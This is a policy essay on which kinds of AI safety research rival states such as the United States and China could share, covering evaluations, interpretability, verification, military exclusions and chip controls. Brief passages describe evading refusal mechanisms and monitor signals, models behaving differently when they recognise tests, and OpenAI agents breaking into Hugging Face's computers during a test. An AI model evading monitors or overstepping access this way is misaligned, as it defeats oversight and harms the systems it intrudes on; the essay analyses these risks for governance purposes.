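The method also has limits that testing newer models would not remove. It compares finished models, not the effects of particular research, so a safety benchmark can correlate strongly with capability even if some method improves the benchmark score without making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across models, the score follows accuracy almost perfectly, but it can still be a fair way to compare methods on one model. They also left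 out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks.

The main difficulty for a treaty between rivals is that it needs safety research that is separable from weapons, whereas Ren and colleagues define safety research as work "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Resistance to attack passes their test, but DARPA wants it for its drones. A low correlation with general capabilities therefore shows only that safety work isn't relabeled capabilities work, not that it has no military use.

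Chen and colleagues measured the effect of research more directly, by testing the same model before and after applying each safety method. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The check was designed to keep the models useful, so it did not reject methods that raised those scores. A laboratory worried about helping armies would have to look for improvements as well.

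### Whether some leakage is acceptable

An advocate of shared research can accept that some of it will benefit militaries and argue that it is still worth doing if it improves safety more than capability. Ren and colleagues call that outcome differential safety progress, and it seems achievable, at least in narrow areas. For example, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, yet Anthropic's agents reduced it in a small model without any clear loss of general ability.

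Gains in safety and in dangerous capability are hard to weigh against each other because an attacker can often fail several times and still succeed, while a safeguard has to work nearly every time. A model that completes an attack in three of ten attempts has about an 83% chance of at least one success in five, if the attempts are independent. The chance would be lower if a defender noticed the early failures and responded. A shared method that made safeguards 20% more reliable and attacks 5% more reliable could still leave a network less safe if the safeguards remained easy to break and the attack had only just become possible.

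Rivals also care about who gains from shared research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* distinguishes the risk of advancing everybody's capabilities from the risk of improving a rival's relative position. If the leading country publishes a method that already makes its own models safer and slightly more capable, the world may become safer on balance, but only its rivals gain capability. The leader might still accept this if an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm it too.

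Automation may shift the balance further towards capability. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some serious failures appear only after a model has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to obtain. On a cyber range, for example, researchers can quickly see whether an attack has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so both people and AI agents could miss systematic errors. Researchers might then overestimate how much safety they had gained in exchange for the capability they had given away.

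Accepting some leakage is therefore easiest to justify when researchers can check the safety gain and have looked for military benefits before publishing. That search would require tests of weapons-relevant capability, and the laboratory could not safely share those tests with all its members.

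## Which AI safety research rival states could share

Rival states can share some AI safety research without sharing all of it. Safety research can include a proof about software, a form for reporting accidents and a simulated network for cyber attacks, but only the network would give people in a weapons programme somewhere to practise. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors published in 2025, compares four areas of research by the risks of working on them with a rival.

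### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint work. Would it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways? Would it help the rival gain on the leader? Would it expose secrets outside AI, such as the layout of a country's computer networks? And would it let a partner deliberately cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use?

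They apply these questions to verification mechanisms (ways to check a claim about an AI system or its computers), protocols (written standards and good practice), shared infrastructure, and evaluations. They find verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but do not rule out any of the four.

Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because it helps confirm claims that states have already made. If a country declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips, a method for checking the number does not improve the model. The parties can also agree in advance on what inspectors may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the host knew how much detail the visitors could see.

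Protocols are well suited to sharing because they record what all the parties already know. Governments can adopt the same standard while working separately, without access to one another's models. The main danger is that states and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because an army could use a computer cluster built for safety experiments to train its own models. Bucknall and colleagues mention CERN as a precedent for pooling the cost of such a cluster. By their criteria, the cooperation most like CERN's, in which members jointly own a large machine, is therefore among the harder kinds. Two years earlier, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly warned that a joint safety project modelled on CERN could spread dual-use technology, and called for careful limits on membership.

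Bucknall and colleagues rate each area only for risk and leave its benefits to later research. A protocol is safe to share largely because it contains little the other side doesn't already know, so sharing it may also bring little benefit. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese official might think verification riskier than they do, since an inspector who counts chips would also see which American chips China had obtained despite export controls.

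A case study of the United States and China finds much more cooperation between universities and companies than between governments. The two governments had held one dedicated dialogue on AI and agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than researchers in any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

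In industry, the best-known example is Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output. The design made it possible to train much deeper networks, and developers worldwide adopted it. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Ordinary research thus advanced the frontier and strengthened Chinese industry without any safety project. Universities check foreign partners against sanctions lists and their equipment against export-control lists, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that such rules rarely reflect a technology's particular features.

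### Theory, interpretability and training

Rivals working on theory and formal methods would exchange theorems, proofs and proof-checking software. Proofs suit rivals unusually well because a computer can check every step, so the reader need not trust the author. Both sides would gain a way to rule out whole classes of failure, and little sensitive information could leak while the methods remain inadequate for language models. Model checking searches the states a system can reach for any that break a rule. Bucknall and colleagues treat it as an exception because it could reveal behaviour unknown to the system's own developers. Rivals could share the method and each run it privately on their own systems.

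Theoretical work may still have military uses that nobody expected. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than finished software, but its possible misuse can be harder to identify. Training on human feedback is an example of theoretical work whose possible misuse was hard to identify.

Interpretability researchers would share methods, software and findings about particular models. If they discovered which part of a model makes it refuse dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model could write requests that do not activate that part, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The survey still argues against restricting the research, because understanding a complex system has often strengthened both attack and defence.

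That argument is convincing for open-weight models, because anyone can already remove their refusals with further training. It is weaker for a company's monitoring system that watches for particular internal signals, because attackers could learn from published signals what to avoid. Rivals could therefore share the methods but keep secret the signals their own monitors use.

Each side's gain from sharing research depends on unanswered questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses whether researchers could detect when a model deliberately does badly in a test, and whether they could check what a data centre's chips are being used for. Either capability would help rivals trust each other's claims. But the paper also discusses how interpretability could draw out more of a model's abilities, which would be useful to a weapons programme too.

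Alignment training is harder to share. The parties would have to exchange training recipes and data, though both would gain from a method that made dangerous failures rarer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state might share a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, as long as sharing it revealed no sensitive information. But developers treat their best recipes as commercial secrets, and a recipe that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to an army.

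Methods that remove dangerous knowledge from models are a partial exception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, and for "unlearning" methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model and withstand later retraining. Removing information about pathogens from a model does not help a biological weapons programme. Sharing the filters requires more care, because a detailed list of papers and techniques to exclude would also help someone who wanted to build a weapon. Rivals could share the filtering software and withhold the most sensitive entries on the list.

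### Robustness and evaluations

Sharing robustness research would help both sides protect chatbots, driverless cars and other civilian systems, but the attacks and defences they exchanged could also help an army. The risk depends partly on what the researchers publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reporting overall results, broad categories of attack and examples with the dangerous details removed, and deciding whether to release anything else by how much it would help an attacker. Rivals could follow the same rule for chatbots. Work on recognising vehicles from the air would still be a poor choice, since an enemy could learn how often camouflage succeeds even from an overall result.

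Research on evaluation methods concerns how to measure a model, whatever the test is about. For instance, a model may score well because the questions were in its training data, or behave better because it recognises a test. If an American and a Chinese institute measured such effects in the same way, each could interpret the other's results. Joint work would also help because few institutes can write equally good tests in English and Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues expect little leakage from foundational work of this kind.

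They are more worried about elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Telling models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to raise scores, and some developers now build it into their products. The 2026 Singapore Consensus nevertheless recommends that evaluation reports state the elicitation procedure, since nobody can interpret or repeat a test without knowing it.

The same problem is more serious in tests of dangerous capabilities, which can also expose national secrets. To test whether a model could black out a city, evaluators need to know how a power grid's control systems are connected. Yet the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group is Chinese, proposes joint evaluations of critical infrastructure, including systems that cross borders. Two friendly neighbours with a common grid might agree to that.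 The United States and China would have to use an invented grid, and each would still learn how the other thinks about attacking one.

Rival states could share risk thresholds instead of tests. They might agree, for example, that a developer must add safeguards before releasing a model that can take over a company network of a given size without human help. The Singapore Consensus lists carefully defined risk thresholds among the things competitors might share out of self-interest. Each state would then run its own secret tests, and both would know when a new model was cause for concern. But one state could use an easy test to declare its models safe, and the other could not check the test.

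Researchers disagree somewhat about how promising evaluations are for cooperation. The Singapore Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on "risk evaluations", although they rate evaluations as one of the more difficult areas. The two positions are compatible, because both allow for sharing some evaluations and withholding others. The Consensus is not an independent check on the earlier work, because Bucknall, Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Fazl Barez contributed to both.

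The Consensus does add Chinese participation. Its steering committee included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, all from institutions in Beijing or Shanghai, and its contributors came from Alibaba and Huawei as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The World Internet Conference also puts coordinated evaluations first among its five proposals, under which participants would begin by exchanging methods and only gradually accept each other's results. Chinese researchers therefore seem at least as willing as Western ones to work together on evaluations. An American official might reply that the country behind in frontier AI has more to learn from joint tests.

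### Incidents and verification

The parties would use a common form for reporting incidents and, if they trusted each other enough, share the completed reports. The World Internet Conference suggests fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of harm, and would also include near misses, as airlines do. The Singapore Consensus also draws a comparison with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. Each side would get early warning of a failure that might soon occur in its own systems.

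An incident report can disclose a weakness before anyone has fixed it, or reveal that an AI system failed inside a ministry, so it is much easier for states to agree on a reporting form than to fill it in. The World Internet Conference found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six of the 24 countries it assessed, and for cross-border notification and exercises in seven. Rivals could begin with a simulated AI emergency, which would let them practise passing on information and mobilising staff without revealing a real failure. The World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise in April 2026 to test how countries would do this during an outbreak.

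Even reviews of published evidence depend on politics. Bucknall and colleagues praise the first international report on AI safety, an interim version from 2024, as a joint effort of 30 countries that included the United States and China. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list China but not the United States among the countries that nominated members of the report's advisory panel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests an even smaller step, surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and which remedies they trust. It predicts that many of the answers will be contradictory at first.

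Verification research would produce ways to check compliance with an agreement. One method is for a developer to save copies of a model at regular intervals during training. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training between the two saved copies with the declared data, and sees whether the result matches. If the developer lied about a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is roughly

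1 − (1 − f)^k

If a developer lied about 5% of the intervals in a training run, an inspector who repeated 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If the run had 1,000 intervals of equal length, this would take only 6% of the original computing power. But the inspector would need the training data and the saved copies of the model, which a developer wants to keep from a rival. Cryptographers are trying to solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but these proofs still take a great deal of computing power for large models.

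Developing such methods together would also reveal something about each side's chips and data centres, and a partner could insert a flaw that would let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues recommend doing the work in the open and paying outsiders who find faults. Joint development would give each side confidence in the finished method that it would lack if the other had built it alone.

Some people who do not want a joint laboratory still support verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would keep China out of a project led by the United States and its allies, but would use that project as a place for arms-control-style monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have Washington and Beijing try out verification first and invest in shared research infrastructure later.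 Both plans reverse the order at CERN, where the joint machine came first and outsiders visited to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

*The Closing Window* (2026) goes beyond sharing research and proposes that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. This would help prepare for verification and give warning of dangerous progress. Disclosing the locations would also give each military a list of targets, although satellites can already find the largest sites.

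### Sharing the safety of weapons

Rivals sometimes share safety technology even for weapons, as the United States did with permissive action links. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American efforts to do this in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that success depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

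The permissive action links of the early 1960s were simple electromechanical locks that kept part of a warhead's arming system disconnected until someone entered the right code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about them at a conference in Michigan. A Soviet engineer who understood the principle could design a version for Soviet warheads. Later American locks were deep inside the warhead and disabled it after several wrong codes. Helping a rival install one of those would have meant discussing the design of both countries' weapons.

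More complex technology requires engineers to work side by side, and each side then risks exposing secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together this way in the 1990s to protect plutonium and enriched uranium, using fences, radiation detectors and new ways of tracking the material. It helped that some of the scientists had met in 1988 during the Joint Verification Experiment, when each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American money also helped, since Russia could barely pay its guards.

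Cooperation with China went badly. Chinese weapons scientists asked about permissive action links in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration would not share them. American and Chinese laboratories did begin to work together on securing nuclear material, but that ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The work stopped because the Americans lost what trust they had, not because accounting for plutonium had become more complex.

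There are few cases, and the Russian one is weaker evidence about rivals than it seems, because Russia in the 1990s was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington. The Soviet case of the 1960s, in which the Americans shared only an idea, is the better guide to the United States and China now.

For AI, the counterpart of an early lock would be a safety measure that one side can describe in a few pages and the other can build alone. One example would be a rule that a military system must stop and wait for a human order when it loses contact with its commander. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", which would presumably restrict who could run a powerful model. If such a lock depended on a chip's design or on how a company stores its model's weights, it would resemble the later nuclear locks, and sharing it would require much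 more trust.

This approach has an advantage over CERN's, because nobody has to pretend that the research has no military use. Governments know that they are helping an adversary's armed forces and can decide whether the lower risk of an accident is worth it. But officials would control the work and much of it would be secret, so it could not draw in hundreds of scientists as CERN did. Armies may also be tempted to deploy more weapons if they are safer, or to keep them on higher alert.

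### A joint project on evaluation methods

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agreed to study evaluation methods together, in an arrangement like CERN's 1967 agreement with Serpukhov, which exchanged equipment for accelerator time under a joint committee. They choose an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which both could download anyway. They investigate why two laboratories that give the same model the same test often report different scores.

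*Staff.* Each side appoints six scientists to a supervising committee, as in 1967, and ten researchers to a joint team. The researchers spend three months together in Singapore and the rest of the year at home.

*Data.* The test covers school mathematics, general science and the instructions on medicine packets, with half of the questions in Chinese and half in English. Bucknall and colleagues suggest false or biased content as a safe subject for joint evaluations, but the two governments would quarrel over what is false about Taiwan. The number of questions depends on the precision the team wants. To measure a score p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, it needs

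n = 1.96²p(1 − p)/E²

Measuring a score of about 70% with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 8,070 questions, so each side writes about 4,000. Both sides keep every answer the model gives, much as CERN's physicists took home film from the bubble chambers.

Each side uses eight advanced chips of its own, which avoids the export licences that delayed CERN's shipments. The team asks each question in ten ways, ten times each, for a total of 800,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer and about 140 billion calculations per token, this comes to 1.1 × 10²⁰ calculations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, eight of them would finish in about ten hours. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would occupy all 16 chips for about 31 years, so the project could not secretly produce a new frontier model.

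The team publishes its papers, its software and three-quarters of the questions. It holds back the remaining questions for a year so that developers cannot train models on them, then publishes those too.

The computers, the questions and the model would reveal almost nothing of military value. The most likely leak is a better elicitation technique. If the researchers found a way of prompting the model that raised its mathematics score from 70% to 80%, either side could immediately try it on a secret test of cyber attacks. The committee could stop publication, but both teams would already know the technique, so this would only keep it from third countries.

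To prevent this, the agreement could allow only techniques that were public before the project began. The team could still explain most differences between scores, which come from things like how a question is worded or how a program marks the answer. But it could not find out whether a stronger technique would have changed the results.

The software would be a smaller risk. Somebody could replace the questions about medicine packets with questions about nerve agents, but they could already run such questions on Inspect, a general evaluation program that Britain's AI Security Institute gives away. A hidden backdoor would be more worrying, so both sides would have to inspect the code before running it on their own networks. The team might also stumble on a way around the model's safeguards. Since nobody can recall or centrally repair an open-weight model, the team should report that the weakness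 exists but leave out the working attack.

The people are the hardest part to control. An American researcher who has spent years testing models' cyber-attack capabilities might say over dinner which approaches were a waste of time. A Chinese colleague's questions could show what his institute had not yet worked out. The institutes could send only people who have never worked on dangerous-capability tests, but that would leave some of their best evaluators at home.

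Using an openly released model removes the largest risk of a leak, but it also removes the kind of bargain that made Serpukhov attractive. Each side could do most of the work alone and would need the other mainly for its language and for confidence in the results. The findings might also fail to apply to the newest models, because an older open-weight model may never notice that it is being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, could not treat its evaluations of one Claude model as reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

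### The kinds of research compared

The prospects in the table assume rivals that still talk to each other but share no military secrets.

| Kind of research | What would pass | What could leak | What each side gains | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and formal methods | Theorems, proofs, proof-checking software | Unforeseen military uses | Guarantees it can check for itself | Good |
| Interpretability | Methods and findings on open models | Ways around safeguards, better elicitation | Ways to detect deception in tests | Good, if live monitors stay secret |
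| Alignment training | Recipes, data, filters | More useful military models, trade secrets | Fewer dangerous failures | Mixed; best for removing knowledge |
| Robustness | Attacks and defences | Harder-to-fool weapons, working attacks | Safer civilian systems | Mixed; poor for recognising targets |
| Evaluation methods | Statistics, questions, software | Elicitation techniques | Results that both can interpret | Good on harmless subjects |
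| Dangerous-capability tests | Thresholds, perhaps scores | Training material, national secrets | Warning of dangerous models | Poor beyond thresholds |
| Incident reporting | A common form, then reports | Unrepaired weaknesses | Early warning | Good for the form, harder for reports |
| Verification | Ways to check declared facts | Details of chips and data centres | Confidence in an agreement | Good, if developed openly |

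## Whether governments and AI companies would accept a military exclusion

CERN needed the consent of twelve governments but not of any company. Firms sold it steel, magnets and electronics, but none had customers for its results, so no company lost sales because CERN promised to do no military work. The companies that own the best AI models sell to armed forces, and their home governments would want a say in whether a shared laboratory could borrow a model.

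An exclusion copied from CERN would bind only the laboratory, so OpenAI could lend the laboratory a model and still sell to the Pentagon. AI companies' defence work therefore doesn't rule out an exclusion. But their recent history suggests how long promises to exclude military work might last, and shows what can happen to a company that insists on limits.

### Pledges and defence contracts

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed those commitments. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote on Google's blog that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that "supports national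 security".

Hassabis is also the best-known advocate of a CERN for AGI. The two positions are consistent, since a company can work for its own country's armed forces and still want a civilian laboratory for safety research. But he had already seen a private agreement to exclude military work fail. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a commitment that their technology would never be used for military purposes, according to an August 2024 article in TIME.

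Other developers also moved toward military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for both combat and office use. Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling a month later. In June 2025 the US Army also commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. In Europe, Mistral announced a partnership in February 2025 with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software. A laboratory that barred its members, as well as itself, from military work would have few frontier developers left to recruit.

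### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic wanted to sell its Claude models to the Pentagon but refuse their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. This exclusion was far narrower than the one in CERN's clause. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable for them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. If that safety research succeeded, it would largely remove his objection and help to produce the weapons.

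MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries. The designation required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. This put much more pressure on the company than losing one contract would have, because many of a large AI company's other customers also supply the Pentagon. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private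 industry, to make Anthropic hand over its technology.

Two courts have since ruled on designations made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the first designation was "illegal and baseless" and punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she blocked it permanently. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She also noted that officials had continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

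On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that because it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might one day stop the model from doing authorised work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, though other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

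After these rulings, the government cannot punish an American company for criticising military uses of AI, but the Pentagon can treat limits built into a product as a security risk. A laboratory that supplied no armed forces would not have this problem, since its restrictions could not disrupt a military system. But a company that had promised to keep a model out of military hands, as a condition of sharing it with the laboratory, might face the same designation as Anthropic.

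### Safety institutes and defence ministries

On 14 February 2025, ten days after Google's announcement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

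The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department, told it to lead unclassified tests of AI for risks to national security and to assess the systems of foreign adversaries. Since November 2024 the institute had also chaired a task force on such tests, with members from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and concluded that they trailed American models in performance and security. A Chinese institute that agreed to joint tests with CAISI would be working with an office whose duties include finding weaknesses in Chinese models.

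Both institutes belong to civilian ministries, and testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a nerve agent is not military work, so they could probably join a laboratory with CERN's ban on military work. Their staff would find this harder, because some of what they know about weapons and cyber attacks comes from defence partners who expect them to keep it secret.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to move technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces, is an even greater obstacle to an exclusion. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 called for research results to pass in both directions. This does not prove that every AI laboratory in Beijing works for the army, but a Chinese researcher who came home from a shared laboratory would return to an institute that is officially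 encouraged to pass useful knowledge to the armed forces. Chinese officials can raise a similar concern about a visitor from OpenAI, which has a contract for military prototypes.

CERN may not do military work, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts such work from its rules. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. A European arms maker can therefore develop such systems without following the Act, unless it also sells them for civilian use. Governments can easily accept these exemptions because they do not restrict their armed forces.

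The UN's scientific panel on AI is also limited to non-military matters. The General Assembly set that limit in the panel's founding resolution, which it adopted without a vote, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. The panel only assesses evidence, but the United States still voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing talk about

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation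 On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Neither text excludes military matters, and the talks have since moved towards them. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's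 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms every strike.

The incident channel would be hard to keep civilian. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Officials on the channel could hardly answer without discussing military intentions. The fund manager Stephen Wu adds that much depends on who represents each side and on whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

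Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the part of the official contacts closest to safety research. The two sides set the next dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. CERN's agreements with Dubna and Serpukhov put scientists in charge of the work. Trade negotiators, unlike scientists, can make promises for their governments, but their talks also depend on the state of the trade dispute.

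China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, together with an action plan covering infrastructure, data, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. The plan contains no rule against military work. A body based in Shanghai could attract countries that want affordable AI, but American officials would probably distrust it as Soviet officials distrusted CERN.

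### Chip controls and CoCom

Under CoCom's export controls, CERN could argue that foreign parts made up only a small share of its equipment's value. An AI laboratory could not make the same argument, because the advanced chips that the United States controls would be among its largest expenses, and they took about two-fifths of CFG's budget.

CERN's other option was to keep the machine in Geneva and bring visitors to it. A Soviet physicist needed no export licence to use the proton synchrotron there. The nearest equivalent in AI is giving foreign researchers remote access to a data centre, and the United States has now begun to restrict that too. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asia to train models. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new controls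 to prevent this. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

An institute in Singapore with Chinese members would therefore need American permission for its chips. Switzerland is not on that list, but a Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have capped its chip imports too. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. CERN's host could interpret CoCom's restrictions generously in the 1960s, but a modern host would have less room to do so, because American law still applies to the chips after they leave the United States and researchers at nearly every laboratory want the same few models.

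China is also adding restrictions. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports a Chinese proposal to control exports of AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. American officials have also warned companies that new Chinese rules could restrict travel by foreign and Chinese workers. CERN had to persuade Western governments to release equipment, but a joint AI laboratory might need both sides to release equipment and software and let workers travel.

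The controls do less harm to a small project. Eight Nvidia H200 chips on each side would be enough for a study of evaluation methods like the one described earlier, and China can buy them under licence, although Bessent says it has ordered few. Chinese developers are also moving to domestic hardware. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Chinese researchers could therefore bring their own computers, much as the Soviets replaced the laser that the US government withheld from Serpukhov.

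### The case that an exclusion is attainable

An advocate of a military exclusion should ask for a narrow institute. It might employ thirty people, study only evaluation methods on open-weight models, and publish everything. No company would have to lend it a model, and no government would have to change its defence policy. The members would give up almost nothing, because the exclusion would rule out military work only by those thirty people.

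American policy already leaves room for such an institute. Under a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should control any that need protection by classifying them. Export regulations also exempt the findings of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A duty to publish like CERN's would therefore strengthen the institute's legal position as well as reassure its partners. The exemption would not cover the institute's chips, but a small institute would need few of them.

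The institute would also need a host that neither side controls. Switzerland's 1955 agreement with CERN made the laboratory's premises inviolable, so even Swiss officials need permission to enter. With similar protection, an institute could refuse a demand like the one Hegseth considered making of Anthropic. That protection would not guarantee the institute's survival, because its members could still call their own researchers home.

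Governments have shown interest in this subject. Bessent named model testing as something to discuss with China. The international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China, dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its field as advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but an institute that only compared ways of scoring a test would not regulate anyone. American officials could present it as an extension of talks the president has already approved.

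The retreat of Google and OpenAI from their pledges can support the case for putting a military exclusion in a treaty that no single member can amend. Each company could withdraw its pledge on its own when its interests changed, so the retreat is a poor reason to think that a treaty would fail in the same way.

### The case that it is not

A sceptic could agree with all this but argue that governments would accept the narrow institute because it does not matter to them. At Serpukhov, each side wanted something only the other had, and put up with years of paperwork to get it. An institute without a frontier model, scarce chips or tests of dangerous capabilities has little to offer to justify the same trouble. If it acquired any of these, the companies and defence ministries would want to control it.

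Military questions are also an area where the two leaders have found some agreement. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting extended the understanding on nuclear launches, which Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, to other military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Rival governments have an obvious interest in studying this together, and it may be the subject on which they most need each other, but an institute with CERN's clause could be barred from it because armed forces would be the main users of the results.

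The military exclusion would also not reassure people who already distrust the other side. American officials would think of China's policy of military-civil fusion, and Chinese officials would think of the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. Visitors to CERN could look for signs of weapons work, but a visitor to an AI institute could not tell whether a colleague was passing a useful prompting technique to an army back home.

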